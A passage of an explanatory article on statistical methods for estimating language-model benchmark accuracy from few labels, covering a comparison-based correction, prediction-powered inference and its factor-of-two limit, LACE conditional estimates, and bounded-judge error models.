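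The researchers simulated three models of similar accuracy, with 1,000 questions and 100 repetitions. As the models' errors grew larger, ordinary scores ranked the three much less reliably, while the new estimator held up well. Their formula for a single auxiliary solution x + re + noise explains the difference. The share of variance removed is

(r²σ²/(r²σ² + s²))²,

where σ² is the variance of the model's error and s² is the variance of the noise. With r = 0.8, σ = 1 and s = 0.6, the estimator removes 41% of the variance. With r = 0 it removes nothing. In the real experiments, GPT-5 mini writes its solutions without access to the tested model's answer, so it can't reproduce that answer's chance error, and r = 0 is the closer comparison.

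### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers tested ten models on part of each benchmark and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true accuracy. The next table shows how far their estimates were from that score on average, in percentage points. These distances are recalculated from the estimates because some of the printed improvements don't match them.

| Benchmark | Questions used | Ordinary score | Corrected, GPT-5 mini pairs | Corrected, mixed pairs |
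|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50 of 198 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 15 of 30 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 100 of 1,319 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Of the 60 corrected estimates, 53 were closer to the full score than the ordinary estimate was, six were further away and one was equally close. Four of the six were on AIME, for two models whose ordinary scores on the 15 questions already matched the full score, so any correction could only make them less accurate. The largest of these four errors moved Qwen3-Next's estimate from the correct 73.3% to 78.7%. The other two were small changes on GSM8K.

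In further tests on AIME with 25 questions, the accuracy estimates for all five models moved closer to the full score. Estimates for five models also moved closer with 15 questions when the judging prompt covered only the correctness of the final answer.

Independent noise is an unlikely explanation for this pattern. On GPQA Diamond, the ordinary score was too high for six models and too low for four, yet the correction went in the right direction for all ten in both set-ups. If each model's correction had been equally likely to go either way, all ten would have gone the right way about once in a thousand tries. With GPT-5 mini's pairs, the correction reduced the root-mean-square error from 6.5 to 3.5 points, whereas corrections of the same size that were unrelated to the errors would have raised it to about 7.4.

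But the method's own theory doesn't explain the results either, because the full score contains luck too. Take a model with a 50% chance on every AIME question, and suppose the comparisons reveal exactly how lucky each answer was. The correction would then remove all the luck from the 15 questions and return exactly 50%. The full score is the result of 30 coin tosses, so it would typically miss 50% by 9.1 points. The ordinary score on 15 of those questions would typically miss the full score by the same 9.1 points:

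√(0.25 × (1/15 − 1/30)) = √(0.25/30) = 0.091.

Even a perfect correction would therefore not bring the estimate closer to the full score on average. Differences in difficulty between questions don't change this, because the correction doesn't alter their effect. But the measured error on AIME fell by about half with one set of pairs and by two thirds with the other.

By the same calculation, the average squared error on GPQA Diamond can fall by at most 66%, and only if all the variation in a model's results is luck. The measured reductions were 71% and 67%. Real models answer some questions correctly nearly every time and fail others nearly every time, so the reduction should be well below 66%.

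The improvements must have some other source. The published algorithm averages m and t over the same questions. The improvements would make sense if the correction instead used information about questions outside the subset, for example by averaging m over the whole benchmark and t only over the subset, because it could then adjust for an unusually easy or hard selection. Chance may also have contributed, since the models probably answered the same subset and their errors therefore aren't independent. Seven of the ten models scored lower on the 15 AIME questions than on all 30, so any tendency of the correction to raise scores would have looked like an improvement.

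Dong and colleagues also applied the estimator to complete benchmarks and suggest that it can separate models with equal scores. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both answered 29 of the 30 AIME questions correctly, but the corrected estimates using GPT-5 mini's pairs were 96.9% for GPT-5.2 and 92.7% for Gemini. With the same set-up on the 15-question subset, however, Gemini's estimate was higher, at 99.9% against 96.9%. Because the order reversed, these estimates are poor evidence that one model is better than the other.

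### Saving correct labels instead of questions

A judge is more clearly useful for measurement when questions are plentiful but correct labels are hard to obtain, as with proofs that experts have to grade. *Prediction-powered inference* combines a judge's labels on many answers with experts' labels on a few. Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts check 100 others and find that 75 are right, while the judge approves 82 of the same 100. The judge overestimates accuracy by 7 points on those 100, so the corrected estimate of accuracy is 80 − 7, or 73%.

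The experts' labels correct the judge's bias, and the large pool reduces the random error. How much it helps depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the truth. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the judge's labels can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most

1/(1 − ρ²),

however many answers the judge labels. The proof covers all unbiased methods that use randomly chosen answers and right-or-wrong labels, and ignore the content of the questions.

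Their main theorem concerns a judge whose labels agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model answers correctly. In this case, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the effective number of expert labels.

The reason is that such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. A judge with the same accuracy mislabels 100 answers. In the best case it rejects all 100 wrong answers, so its 100 mistakes are all rejections of right ones. Every answer it approves is then right, but only half of the 200 it rejects are wrong. Experts' labels are still needed to resolve the remaining uncertainty. Before judging, the variance of a result is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Afterwards only the rejected fifth is uncertain, so the average variance across all answers is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. The saving factor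 is 0.09/0.05, or 1.8.

For a model with accuracy A, the same best case gives a factor of exactly 2A.

| Accuracy of the model and the judge | Largest saving factor |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 |
| 75% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 1.98 |

The factor approaches 2 only when the model is nearly always right and the judge never approves a wrong answer. In practice, judges without a reference answer tend to approve too many wrong solutions.

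Dorner and colleagues measured the correlations for models from 2024. On MMLU, where the judge answered each question and approved matching answers, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4's preferences in place of experts', it came close to 2 for some models without reaching it. Dividing MMLU into its 57 subjects made little difference. When Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in only six subjects.

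Letting the judge give probabilities instead of right-or-wrong labels helped somewhat. With this change, Llama 3.1 405B slightly exceeded a factor of 2 when it judged Llama 3 70B, which was 5 percentage points less accurate. A more general version of the theorem covers judges that are better than the model. For the standard estimator, the saving is at most a factor of 4 if the judge makes half as many errors as the model, and at most a factor of 20 if it makes a tenth as many. In these versions, errors are measured after recalibrating the judge's probabilities.

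This bound neither limits nor supports the comparison-based estimator of Dong and colleagues. Dorner and colleagues assume a large supply of further unlabelled answers, which a judge can label in place of experts. In Dong and colleagues' problem, the key already gives the correct answer to every question, but there are too few questions. A benchmark of 30 questions has no larger pool for a judge to label, so reducing the need for expert labels can't make its score more precise.

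### When the judge checks better than the model solves

The factor-of-two bound doesn't apply if checking is much easier for the judge than solving is for the tested model. The possible saving in expert labels then depends on the judge's error rates. The judge in the earlier example approves 90% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones. If half the solutions are right, ρ² is 0.12 and the factor is 1.14, so 100 expert labels would measure accuracy about as precisely as 114 would without the judge.

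GPT-5 did far better on the whole solutions in *Hard2Verify*, where its labels give a ρ² of 0.59 and a factor of about 2.4. The factor can exceed 2 because only 21% of the solutions were right, while GPT-5's labels were right 92% of the time. High accuracy isn't sufficient by itself. Labels that rejected every solution would be right 79% of the time on this set, but they would have no correlation with the truth and would save nothing.

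Bias matters most when the goal is to rank models. Suppose every tested model is right wherever the judge is right and also correctly answers some questions that the judge gets wrong. Those extra correct answers disagree with the judge's, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues prove that in this case, with two possible answers per question, the judge exactly reverses the true ranking. They also show that a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, still ranked models almost perfectly on MMLU. Without expert labels, a less accurate judge with independent errors can therefore rank models better than a more accurate one whose errors depend on the model.

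### Accuracy by difficulty or subject

Researchers often want to know a model's accuracy on hard problems or in one subject, which leaves even fewer labels for each estimate. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use control variates for these estimates in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*. Unlike Dong and colleagues, they collect signals about the tested model's own answers, and these signals can show whether a particular answer was lucky.

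Their method, LACE, compares the labelled questions with all questions of similar difficulty or type. If Ȳ is the share of correct answers among the labelled questions, S̄ is the average signal there and S̄_all is the average signal on all similar questions, the estimate is

Ȳ − β(S̄ − S̄_all).

Suppose a model is right on 60% of the labelled hard questions, and the judge's average score is 0.7 for those answers but 0.6 for all the model's answers to hard questions. Then 60% is probably an overestimate of the model's accuracy on hard questions. If β, the weight given to the difference between the judge's two averages, is 0.8, the estimate falls to 0.6 − 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.6), or 52%. The method still works if the judge is too generous or too strict, because it uses only the difference between the two averages. It fits a separate β for each signal and each level of difficulty.

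Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 3, Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B on 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks, with correct labels for 50, 100 or 200 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge. They used six signals: the judge's average score, the disagreement between its scores under three prompts, the tested model's stated confidence, and three pairwise comparisons of the tested model's answer with answers from other models. The judge made each comparison in both orders.

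LACE reduced the average squared error by a factor of about 5.5 compared with using the labels alone, while the best competing method reduced it by a factor of 2.6. A version of LACE that used only the judge's score reduced it by 5%, and one that used all six signals but the same weights at every difficulty level reduced it by about 36%. The main results combine the signals, so they don't show how much the pairwise comparisons contributed.

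The gain well above 2 is compatible with Dorner and colleagues' theorem, since Claude Opus 4.6 is much stronger than the tested models. It also applies to a narrower target. Zhang and colleagues measured how well LACE recovers a model's results on the same 500 questions. For accuracy on all questions of that kind, the 500 are themselves only a sample, which no judge can change. Their formula for the gain in that case is

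1/(1 − (1 − π)R²),

where π is the share of questions with correct labels and R² is the share of the variation in correctness that the signals explain. With labels for 200 of the 500 questions, the gain can't exceed 2.5 even if the signals explain everything. With labels for 50, the limit is 10.

### Putting limits on a judge's errors

Another approach estimates the judge's error rates together with the model's accuracy. If a share θ of the answers is wrong, the share that the judge flags as wrong is

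FPR + (TPR − FPR)θ,

where TPR is now the share of wrong answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of right answers that it flags. A judge that flags 30% of answers, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, implies that θ is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. If the TPR were only 60%, the same 30% would imply that θ is 40%. With few correct labels, uncertainty about the judge can therefore produce large errors in the estimate.

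In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) limit the error rates to a plausible range. They calculate a 75% credible interval for each rate from the labelled answers, then find the combination of θ, TPR and FPR within those intervals that best fits all the data. For example, if the judge flagged eight of ten wrong answers in the labelled set, the method keeps the TPR between about 60% and 88%. With 100 wrong answers, the interval would be much narrower.

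The limits prevent the estimate from relying on implausible error rates, but they bias it if the true rates lie outside them. If the intervals are accurate, each rate will fall outside its limits about a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues accept this bias in return for lower variance. Their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version with separate limits for the answers the judge was more confident about and those it was less confident about reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels. The gains were largest when there were fewest correct labels.

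If the judge flags right and wrong answers equally often, TPR − FPR in the formula is zero, so the share it flags doesn't depend on θ. More judging then adds no information about the model's accuracy, and only the correct labels help measure it. This can happen on hard problems even if the judge's error rates look good over the whole benchmark, and detecting it requires correct labels for those problems.
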